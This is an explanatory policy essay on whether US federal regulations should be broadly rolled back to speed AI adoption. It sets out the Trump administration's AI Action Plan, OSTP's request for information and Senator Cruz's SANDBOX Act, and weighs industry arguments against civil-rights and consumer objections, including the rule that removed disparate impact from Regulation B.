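# Should US federal regulations be broadly rolled back to speed AI adoption?

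## What the administration set out to roll back

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has worked to remove federal rules that, in its view, slow the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It began with President Biden's AI policies and then widened the effort to all federal regulations, including rules on medicine, transportation and privacy that agencies wrote long before modern AI. Two documents guided the effort, the AI Action Plan that the White House published on July 23, 2025, and a request for information (RFI) that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued that September. An RFI asks the public for facts and views and does not itself change any rule. Business groups, AI companies and free-market think tanks have argued for a rollback, while consumer, civil-rights, labor, environmental and AI safety groups have opposed one or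 been wary of it.

### The kinds of rule, and who can change them

"Rollback" can mean repealing a rule, weakening it, waiving it or no longer enforcing it. Who can do this, and how quickly, depends on the kind of rule.

A statute is a law passed by Congress, and only Congress can amend or repeal it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under a statute. Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads a statute or regulation. Medical privacy has all three. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act in 1996, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote the Privacy Rule under it, and the department also publishes guidance on matters such as removing names from records. The department can rewrite its guidance on its own authority, but it can change the Privacy Rule only within the limits of the act.

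Repealing a regulation generally takes the same procedure as issuing one, according to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, sets out the steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. It takes comments, typically for at least 30 days, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its replies. The change usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Most agencies must also send significant rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for review. People whom the change harms can sue, and a court can strike down a repeal that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. Guidance needs no comment period, and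 an agency can skip the comment period for a regulation if taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress can also repeal a regulation itself or deny an agency the money to enforce it.

A waiver leaves a rule in place but excuses a named party from it for a set time. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, discussed waivers in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). Waivers help when a general rule fits a particular case badly, but an agency needs legal authority to grant them, and excusing only some firms can be unfair or appear unfair. ACUS recommended that agencies consider revising a rule if they keep granting similar waivers from it.

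Ceasing to enforce a rule is harder to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020) explains. A challenger can overcome the presumption if Congress has set guidelines for enforcement, and perhaps if an agency openly adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. But the rule remains law, and a later administration can start enforcing it again, which is a risk for any firm that designs a product around the current leniency.

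Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, often comes up in the same debate. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) describes preemption as express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly states that it displaces state law, and implied when that intention is implicit in the federal law. White House opposition does not displace a state AI law.

### From Biden's executive order to Trump's

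Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 consisted mostly of instructions to the executive branch. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the Treasury had to report on how financial institutions could manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, fell outside the order's definition of an agency, and Biden could only encourage them to act.

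Companies' main direct duty was to report information to the government. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Harris and Jaikaran noted that most models then in use fell below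 the general threshold. A hospital or bank that only bought an AI tool did not have to report anything under these provisions.

Biden did plan further requirements. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and told officials to take steps toward mandatory AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Trump White House later wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That fairly describes the order's direction but, as "foreshadowed" implies, much of the regime did not yet exist.

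Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), making it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where agencies could not do this immediately, they were to grant any exemptions the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. Trump limited all of this to what was "consistent with applicable law". Older statutes and regulations on discrimination, consumer protection or medical devices did not depend on Biden's order, so they stayed in force after it was revoked.

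### The Action Plan's directives

The Action Plan extended the search to any federal rule that hindered AI, whoever had written it. Under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", in the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the White House recommended five actions:

- OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption, and would work with agencies on "appropriate action".
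- OMB would work with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal regulations, guidance, memoranda, policy statements and other documents that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".
- OMB would have agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI-related funds, and limit funding where those rules might make the award less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934.
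- Officials would review FTC investigations begun under Biden, along with the commission's final orders, for undue burdens on AI. The White House named no lead office for this.

None of these recommendations changes a rule until an agency acts on it, which is why the law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the plan "not self-executing". OMB's review of federal rules has the most authority behind it because it draws on Executive Order 14192 of January 31, 2025, which requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one. But OMB cannot repeal a statute, and an agency must normally go through notice and comment to repeal a regulation. Agencies can withdraw guidance and internal memoranda much faster.

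The funding recommendation could have effects without new regulation because the notice-and-comment requirement does not cover grants. The White House again told agencies to stay within applicable law. The FCC's task was only to evaluate, and preempting a state law would require a further step with a statutory basis.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wrote that the bottleneck was the limited uptake of AI tools, particularly in large, established organizations, and not necessarily the supply of tools. It attributed slow adoption in sectors such as health care to distrust or poor understanding of AI, complicated regulations, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. Repealing regulations would address only some of these causes, and the lack of standards may call for more official rules or guidance. The White House accordingly proposed national standards for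 AI systems in particular industries. It also wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to enable regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under waivers and supervision.

### The request for information

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* on September 26, 2025, and took comments until October 27. The notice covered statutes, forms and administrative processes as well as regulations, which was more than the plan had asked for. OSTP mainly argued that most federal rules were written on the assumption that a human does the work, that someone can trace a decision to a person and assign legal responsibility for it, and that a product stays the same after an agency approves it. For example, a diagnostic tool that its maker updates continuously fits badly into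 a system that approves each version of a medical device separately.

OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five categories.

| Category | Example | Remedy OSTP suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule requires human supervision of a task that AI could perform | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programs or conditional approvals |
| Structural incompatibility | A statute requires a human decision-maker | New legislation or a comprehensive revision of the regulations |
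| Lack of regulatory clarity | A law plausibly covers an AI system, but firms have no criteria for compliance | Guidance, interpretive rules, standards or stated enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | Guidance stops federal employees from using AI on work computers for reasonable purposes | None specified |
| Organizational factors | An agency could grant flexibility, but its staff do not know that it can | None specified; OSTP asked for proposals |

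Only the "direct hindrance" category consists of rules aimed at AI, and OSTP's example was a restriction on the government's own staff. A lack of clarity may call for more guidance, and if staff do not know their powers, an agency can train them without changing any rule. For a regulatory mismatch, OSTP thought that applying the rule flexibly could often preserve its purpose. Much of what OSTP was looking for was therefore clarification or updating, which would not count as a rollback.

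OSTP asked six questions in the RFI. It asked which AI activities federal rules were holding back and which specific provisions were responsible, with legal citations where possible. It also asked which waivers and similar tools agencies were underusing, and what changes would make incompatible regimes workable "while preserving regulatory objectives". The last two questions covered the most useful forms of clarification and the organizational barriers inside government. OSTP did not ask in any of the six for evidence of the harm that a rule prevents, so the comments are a better guide to what respondents found burdensome than to whether a rule's benefits justified the burden. In *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules*, the law firm Crowell & Moring urged affected companies to consider commenting and identified health care and transportation as the sectors OSTP had marked as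 ripe for reform.

OSTP, the office in charge of finding rules to remove, also wrote that the country could not realize AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation". It said that suitable policy frameworks protect the public and build the trust that leads to faster adoption. OSTP agreed with many of the rollback's critics on this point, at least in principle.

Agencies may have used some of the comments without saying so, but no OSTP summary of them, or list of rules chosen for change because of them, had come to light by early October 2026. OSTP had said in advance that it would not reply to individual submissions. In written testimony to the House science committee in January 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios (2026) said that his office was coordinating the Action Plan across the government and that innovators needed "regulatory clarity and certainty". Democrats at the hearing criticized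 the administration's campaign against state AI rules, Lima-Strong (2026) reported. In July 2026 Kratsios released a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, that called for fewer regulatory barriers, according to *White House Science Report* by the news agency ANI (2026). The Kratsios report dealt with the American research system rather than the comments.

### New controls on advanced models in 2026

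By mid-2026 the administration was also tightening its control over the most advanced models. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). Outsiders had trouble judging because many details were confidential, according to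 an August report, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). A new task force then had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

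These controls governed the release of a few powerful models, while the Action Plan and the RFI dealt largely with how hospitals, carmakers and other users could put AI to work. An administration can consistently want strict control over releasing such models and light rules for using AI, and Kratsios was still calling for fewer regulatory barriers in July. Some in the industry nevertheless saw a reversal. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation told Politico that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. The comparison has some basis, since Biden's order made developers report on their largest models, whereas Trump's Commerce Department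 forced a company to withdraw two models.

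## The case for rolling back federal rules

Supporters of a rollback argue that many federal rules block useful AI by accident, because their drafters assumed that a person would do the work. They also argue that compliance costs burden small firms most, that delay leads to lost lives and slower growth, and that overregulation could give China the lead in AI. Much of the detail comes from comments that business groups and think tanks sent to OSTP in October 2025.

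### Rules written for human operators

Federal aviation rules require pilots to hold a certificate and a medical clearance. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, called such requirements sensible for people but absurd for an autonomous system. Similarly, a truck driver who stops on the shoulder must set out warning devices in three places within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Aurora and Waymo, two developers of self-driving vehicles, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. By October 2025, some carriers had a temporary waiver to use them, according to TechNet (2025), a trade group of technology executives.

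Commenters usually propose a performance standard, which sets a required result and leaves the method open. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would have regulators test whether a vehicle can hold its lane rather than whether its steering wheel is a certain size. TechNet suggested requiring a self-driving system to show a safety record at least as good as human drivers'. That test could be demanding, and it would replace the old rule rather than just remove it.

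Waivers already exist for such cases, but they can be slow. In January 2018, General Motors asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for drivers. NHTSA took 15 months to seek public comment, and General Motors withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. Supporters argue that such delays lead to crashes that safer vehicles would have prevented. They make the same argument about medical software that could catch a cancer or a stroke sooner. The General Motors case is good evidence that the process can be slow, but it doesn't show how many deaths the delay caused, since NHTSA never determined whether the car was as safe as a conventional one.

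### Small firms, growth and China

Legal review and documentation are largely fixed costs, so they burden small companies more. A $200,000 review takes 10% of annual revenue at a company with $2 million in revenue and 0.01% at one with $2 billion. The R Street Institute applied this argument to FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud services need before federal agencies can use them. The institute put the wait at 6 to 18 months and proposed 30 to 90 days for routine, low-risk AI tools.

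Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited a projection that AI could raise US economic growth by 10 to 20% over a decade. The projection does not show how much deregulation would add.

Fruits and colleagues made a more general case for waiting, which they called "strategic forbearance". A rule written too early can lock in a mistake, while a regulator who waits can learn from real use. Their model was commercial spaceflight, where Congress barred most federal passenger-safety rules for years from 2004 unless a serious incident occurred. The government still licensed launches and protected the public, and companies had to tell passengers the risks and get their written consent. The precedent fits AI products whose users knowingly accept a risk, but it is a weaker guide for products that affect pedestrians or loan applicants who have not agreed to that risk.

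The administration has emphasized competition with China most. Michael Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in their introduction to the AI Action Plan that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has warned that Chinese leadership in AI would spread state surveillance. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, Kraus (2026) accepted that deregulation can help AI development but pointed out that some policies against China add rules, such as a proposal to require location tracking in advanced chips. Cruz also credits light rules for America's lead over Europe in internet companies, but Kraus replied that most major European technology rules came after the American firms were dominant.

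### What companies and their allies asked for

The leading AI companies sent their main requests in March 2025, while the White House was preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI wanted federal law to override burdensome state rules and companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government. It also suggested temporary waivers from FedRAMP. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on advanced models, and asked for export controls that burdened American firms less. Meta defended openly available models. All three wanted to keep training on copyrighted material as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic asked for a larger government role, with federal testing of models for national security risks and tighter controls on chip exports. Like the others, it sought faster permits for energy projects and faster government purchasing of AI. None of the four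 made repealing rules for hospitals, banks or carmakers its central request.

The business groups were more specific about federal rules, but they disagreed about NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. TechNet, which summed up its position as "modernizing, not multiplying" regulation, wanted every agency to accept the framework as evidence of due care. The Chamber wanted it revised, partly because states were building it into their laws. Both groups asked for more technical staff at the agencies, since regulators who lack expertise are slow to grant approvals.

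The think tanks and advocacy groups also differed in emphasis. The R Street Institute focused on energy, self-driving vehicles, cybersecurity and copyright, and called copyright perhaps the most significant impediment. Fruits and colleagues wanted more waivers, expiry dates on future AI regulations, and an audit of rules that assume a human operator. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked for a temporary federal moratorium on new AI rules. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, backed Cruz's waiver bill as a way to cut red tape.

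### Six rules named in the comments

The last column of the table gives each rule's position at the date shown.

| Rule | What it requires | Change sought | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight of medical software | Review of software that counts as a medical device, and sometimes of later changes to it | Clarification of which software is exempt, and easier updates | August 2025: updated guidance let makers get planned changes approved in advance. January 2026: the FDA eased its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions |
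| Federal vehicle safety standards | Equipment for a human driver, such as a foot-operated brake | Removal of those requirements for fully self-driving vehicles, and wider exemptions | June 2025: NHTSA moved to speed up exemptions. September 2025: it announced plans to amend several standards |
| Bank guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) | Extensive documentation, testing and oversight of the models banks use | Clarification, with a safe harbor or carve-outs for low-risk models | October 2025: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told small banks they could fit their checks to their risks |
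| Limits on financial data (Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act) | Notice and a chance to opt out before some sharing of customers' data | Clarification for anonymized data, and explicit exceptions for fraud prevention | October 2025: limits in force; only Congress can change those in the act |
| FedRAMP | Security approval of cloud services, which firms may have to repeat when they add AI features | Temporary waivers and a faster route | October 2025: a streamlined process, FedRAMP 20x, was under way, with priority for AI |
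| Suspicious-activity reports | Human review and filing of banks' reports on possible crime, as the Chamber reads the rules | Permission for controlled AI filing, or pilot programs | October 2025: no explicit permission for fully automated filing |

Only the vehicle request would mainly remove requirements. The others are for clearer guidance, narrower coverage or faster approval. The Chamber's complaint about suspicious-activity reports is also partly about uncertainty. Richards wrote that the regulations require human review, but then wrote that they don't clearly permit or prohibit full automation. If the second statement is right, the Treasury could remove the obstacle by clarifying its rule. The Chamber did ask for outright repeal of other rules, such as outdated FDA provisions on electronic records.

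### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant with high credit card balances and a new job scores 14%. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles that applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must send notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the reasons or explain the right to ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not an adequate answer. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

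On a traditional scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts points, so the lender can list the factors that lowered the score the most. A neural network can combine factors in ways that are harder to separate. In this example, the model predicts a 14% risk with both problems, but would have predicted 5% with only one of them and 4% with neither.

The lender can still construct reasons afterward. A common method, Shapley values, averages what each factor adds over every possible order of introducing the factors. High balances add 1 percentage point if they come first and 9 if they come second, for an average of 5. The new job also averages 5. The lender can therefore give both reasons, and the applicant could qualify by fixing either one. With hundreds of interacting factors, different methods may rank the reasons differently. A lender may then prefer a simpler model even if it predicts default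 less well.

Richards proposed an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders that run such models under internal governance and meet the act's transparency requirements, but did not specify the conditions. A narrow version could protect a lender that tests its explanation method, keeps records and sends each applicant the reasons for its decision. The act already shields lenders that rely in good faith on the bureau's official interpretations, so the bureau could probably create this version without Congress. Applicants might have less recourse, however, if the reasons proved wrong.

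A broader safe harbor, which would require changing the statute, would let internal checks replace individual reasons. Some applicants would gain, because a more accurate model might approve people whom a simpler one rejects. But refused applicants would find it harder to spot mistakes, such as another person's debt on file, or to learn what to change before applying again. Fruits and colleagues objected that explanations do not directly advance equal approval rates for similarly qualified groups. That may be true, but equal approval rates would not replace the benefit of finding errors.

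### The complaint about state laws

Much of the industry's case concerns state laws, which a federal rollback would not change. The Chamber put them ahead of every federal barrier in its comments, and Americans for Prosperity warned that a patchwork of state policies threatened American leadership in AI. TechNet asked for federal preemption, as did Fruits and colleagues. Supporters often cite the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but a bill imposes no compliance costs unless it becomes law.

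Some of the largest cost estimates are also for state laws. Richards cited a forecast that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with up to 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less in output, though the law had not yet taken effect. Fruits and colleagues cited an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over a decade. Repealing a federal regulation would not reduce any of these costs, and might encourage states to replace it with rules of their own.

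### The SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act*, which Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate on September 10, 2025, would create a general waiver system. Companies could test or temporarily sell AI products without following particular federal regulations or guidance. The waivers would not cover statutes, so a lender could get relief from Regulation B but would still have to give reasons for denying credit, as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

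An applicant would need to fall under US jurisdiction and have, or plan to set up, a business based or incorporated in the United States. It would have to name each rule it wanted waived and give its reasons, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits could include the efficiency of the applicant's own business. The listed risks are harm to health and safety, "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, and unfair or deceptive practices. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not listed separately, although some cases might count as unfair practices.

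The process would work as follows:

- OSTP would send a complete application to the responsible agencies within 14 days.
- Each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection and could proceed.
- An agency that refused would have to explain the risks and why it could not approve part of the request. The company could appeal to OSTP, which would have 60 days to decide and could overrule the agency.
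- Before a waiver took effect, the company would sign an agreement on reducing the risks. It would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and publicly warn consumers about the test.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. OSTP would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement and could not correct the problem. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order, but agencies could not punish a company for breaking a waived rule if it was following its agreement.

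OSTP could also apply for waivers itself, and if an agency refused, OSTP would decide its own appeal. Once a waiver was granted, companies could apply to use it. An office with a mandate to advance AI could therefore overrule the agency with expertise in the risk, which goes well beyond coordination.

Permanent repeal would begin with an annual message, due around May 1, in which OSTP would list rules that Congress should repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. OSTP would also list rules it thought Congress should repeal "for any reason". Congress would have 60 legislative days to act under a fast-track procedure that, as Kraus explained, avoids the Senate filibuster and needs only simple majorities.

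Critics object mainly to the bill's breadth. On September 22, 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text partly supports that description, since it covers almost any federal rule and any product that uses AI even "in part". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to OSTP's power to override agencies and said that missed deadlines would produce automatic waivers. The claim about automatic waivers slightly overstates the text, which says OSTP "may proceed" but does not require it to. A coalition letter hosted by the Writers Guild of America West complained that agencies would have to consult industry and technical experts but not the people at risk. Goodwin warned in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that OSTP could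 hand out exemptions as political favors.

Supporters reply that the waivers are temporary and that companies must plan for risks and remain liable to consumers. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* points to the required reports to Congress on whether waivers worked. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* includes an endorsement from the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology and welcomed the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". Meta praised the proposal's broad scope. Microsoft said it appreciated Cruz's leadership on AI governance and looked forward to working with the committee on the bill, but did not explicitly endorse it.

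Cruz has attracted little visible support for the bill in Congress. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, showed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in September 2025 that he was working on a House version, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework*. Congress was also divided over adding rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for heavier AI regulation among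 members of the new Congress, but noted that Trump could veto it.

If Congress does not pass the SANDBOX Act before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Cruz will have to reintroduce it. A narrower version of the idea has appeared in a separate bill, the CLARITY Act, as "AI Innovation Labs" for financial companies. Civil-rights and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders to oppose that provision, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (September 2026).

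## The case for keeping federal protections

Opponents of a broad rollback argue that existing rules protect people whether a person or a program makes the decision. A family denied an apartment because of its race is no better off if the denial came from a screening program instead of a landlord. They also object that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which rules hinder AI but not what harm those rules prevent.

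The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, made both points in its comments and called on OSTP to withdraw the RFI. EPIC drew the opposite conclusion from OSTP's point that most federal rules predate modern AI, arguing that such rules leave gaps and people need more protection. It added that removing rules now would penalize companies that had spent money on compliance and reward those that had not. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) also called on OSTP to withdraw the RFI and start again by asking how to update US law for the risks of AI.

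The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) can reply that it never asked for the removal of useful rules. OSTP wrote in its notice that it was "especially interested" in rules that serve important purposes but contain requirements AI systems cannot meet. Commenters were free to describe a rule's benefits, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center did. The notice-and-comment process also lets defenders of a regulation comment again before an agency repeals it. The objection to the request for information is stronger for guidance, waivers and enforcement, where an agency can often act without asking the public again.

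Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which favors "strategic forbearance" on new AI rules, wants the government to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI. Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) contains a similar list, including the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the law on children's online privacy. Public Citizen also wants new federal standards, such as testing and independent audits of high-impact systems before release. The group argued that regulation cannot be chilling innovation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached record valuations under current rules. Those valuations are good evidence that federal rules have not stopped companies from building AI, but they show little about whether the rules stop a hospital or bank from using it.

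### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, shortly before the White House published its own AI plan, more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan, announced by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The members included the Service Employees International Union, Friends of the Earth, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). The groups accused technology companies of writing the White House plan for their own benefit, and said AI policy should deliver stable jobs, affordable clean energy, online safety for children and relief from technology monopolies. They also wanted teachers, workers, health care providers, parents and the communities most affected to decide where AI is used, and to be able to rule out some uses.

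The coalition left concrete proposals to its members, who work on very different issues. Its launch statement therefore shows how broad the opposition was, but the arguments for keeping particular rules come from the individual groups.

### Civil rights and disparate impact

The main civil-rights dispute is over disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. Suppose a lender's model uses ZIP codes and, without data on race, approves 60% of white applicants but only 40% of Black applicants. A Black applicant who sues would first have to show that the use of ZIP codes causes the gap. The lender could respond that ZIP codes help it predict default, which is a legitimate business need. The applicant could still win by showing that another method would predict default equally well with less disparity. For example, a model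 that uses rent payments instead might approve 58% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants. If no such alternative exists, the lender can keep its model.

If the law required proof of intent, the applicant would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of race. Civil-rights groups argue that such proof is often impossible to find in an AI system. Nobody may have intended the result, and it may be unclear how a complex model used a ZIP code or a school record.

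The Center for Democracy and Technology and 33 other groups feared that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would treat civil-rights protections as obstacles. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they wrote that "civil-rights law is not a regulatory mismatch". OSTP named no civil-rights law in its request for information, but it listed explanation, liability and human oversight among the areas where old assumptions may not suit AI. The groups regard all three as safeguards.

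In his comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards asked for the change that these groups feared. He wrote that discrimination claims involving AI should generally require proof of intent, and proof that the model "actually incorporated protected-class information". He argued that statistical gaps can arise from harmless causes or chance, and that companies afraid of lawsuits may abandon accurate models. Defending such a model costs money even if the company wins, but a gap alone does not establish liability under the doctrine, because the company can show a business need. Richards's second condition would also exclude the ZIP-code case, since the lender's model never received data on race, and it might protect even a lender that chose ZIP codes deliberately to exclude Black applicants.

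The administration had already begun to abandon disparate impact when OSTP issued the RFI. On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withdrew fair-housing guidance that September, including its advice on targeted online advertising, and proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026.

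The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further on April 22, 2026, when it issued a final rule, effective July 21, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The regulation had recognized the doctrine since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). A neutral factor such as a ZIP code now violates the regulation only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favor or disadvantage a protected group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

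The bureau justified the rule mainly by arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the rule on this ground, as a correction of theories that had stretched the statute. NCLC replied that Congress modeled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had accepted the doctrine, and that regulators of both parties had read the act that way for decades. Courts will have to settle the question, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers have also sued, filing on October 29, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

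The rule's effects will vary by type of loan. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can still bring them whatever HUD does with its own regulation. People seeking credit cards, car loans or personal loans will depend more on state law. The bureau still requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, so the change does not help lenders whose models are hard to explain.

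Civil-rights groups also argue that withdrawing guidance hinders adoption. Companies still have to obey the underlying statutes but have less official advice on how to do so, which is the kind of uncertainty OSTP said it wanted to reduce. This objection is strong where the statute has not changed, although some companies may prefer no guidance to demanding guidance. The alliance and its co-signers asked the government to restore the HUD guidance and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's advice on hiring software. In July 2026, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other groups went further and urged a commission of House Democrats to support writing disparate impact into statute for AI.

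### Consumers and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer groups focused on the Action Plan's instruction to review FTC cases from the Biden years and set aside orders that unduly burden AI innovation. EPIC warned in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that a broad reading of this instruction would put business interests ahead of the FTC's job of protecting consumers from unfair and deceptive practices.

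The FTC first acted on the instruction in December 2025, when it set aside an order against Rytr, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive consumers, partly because some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted the order, which banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

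The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that Rytr had not broken the law. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception in at least three situations: it provides deceptive marketing material, it sells an inherently deceptive product, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC found none of these in the complaint. Rytr's tool could help an honest customer write a first draft, and the FTC had never alleged that anyone published a false review made with it.

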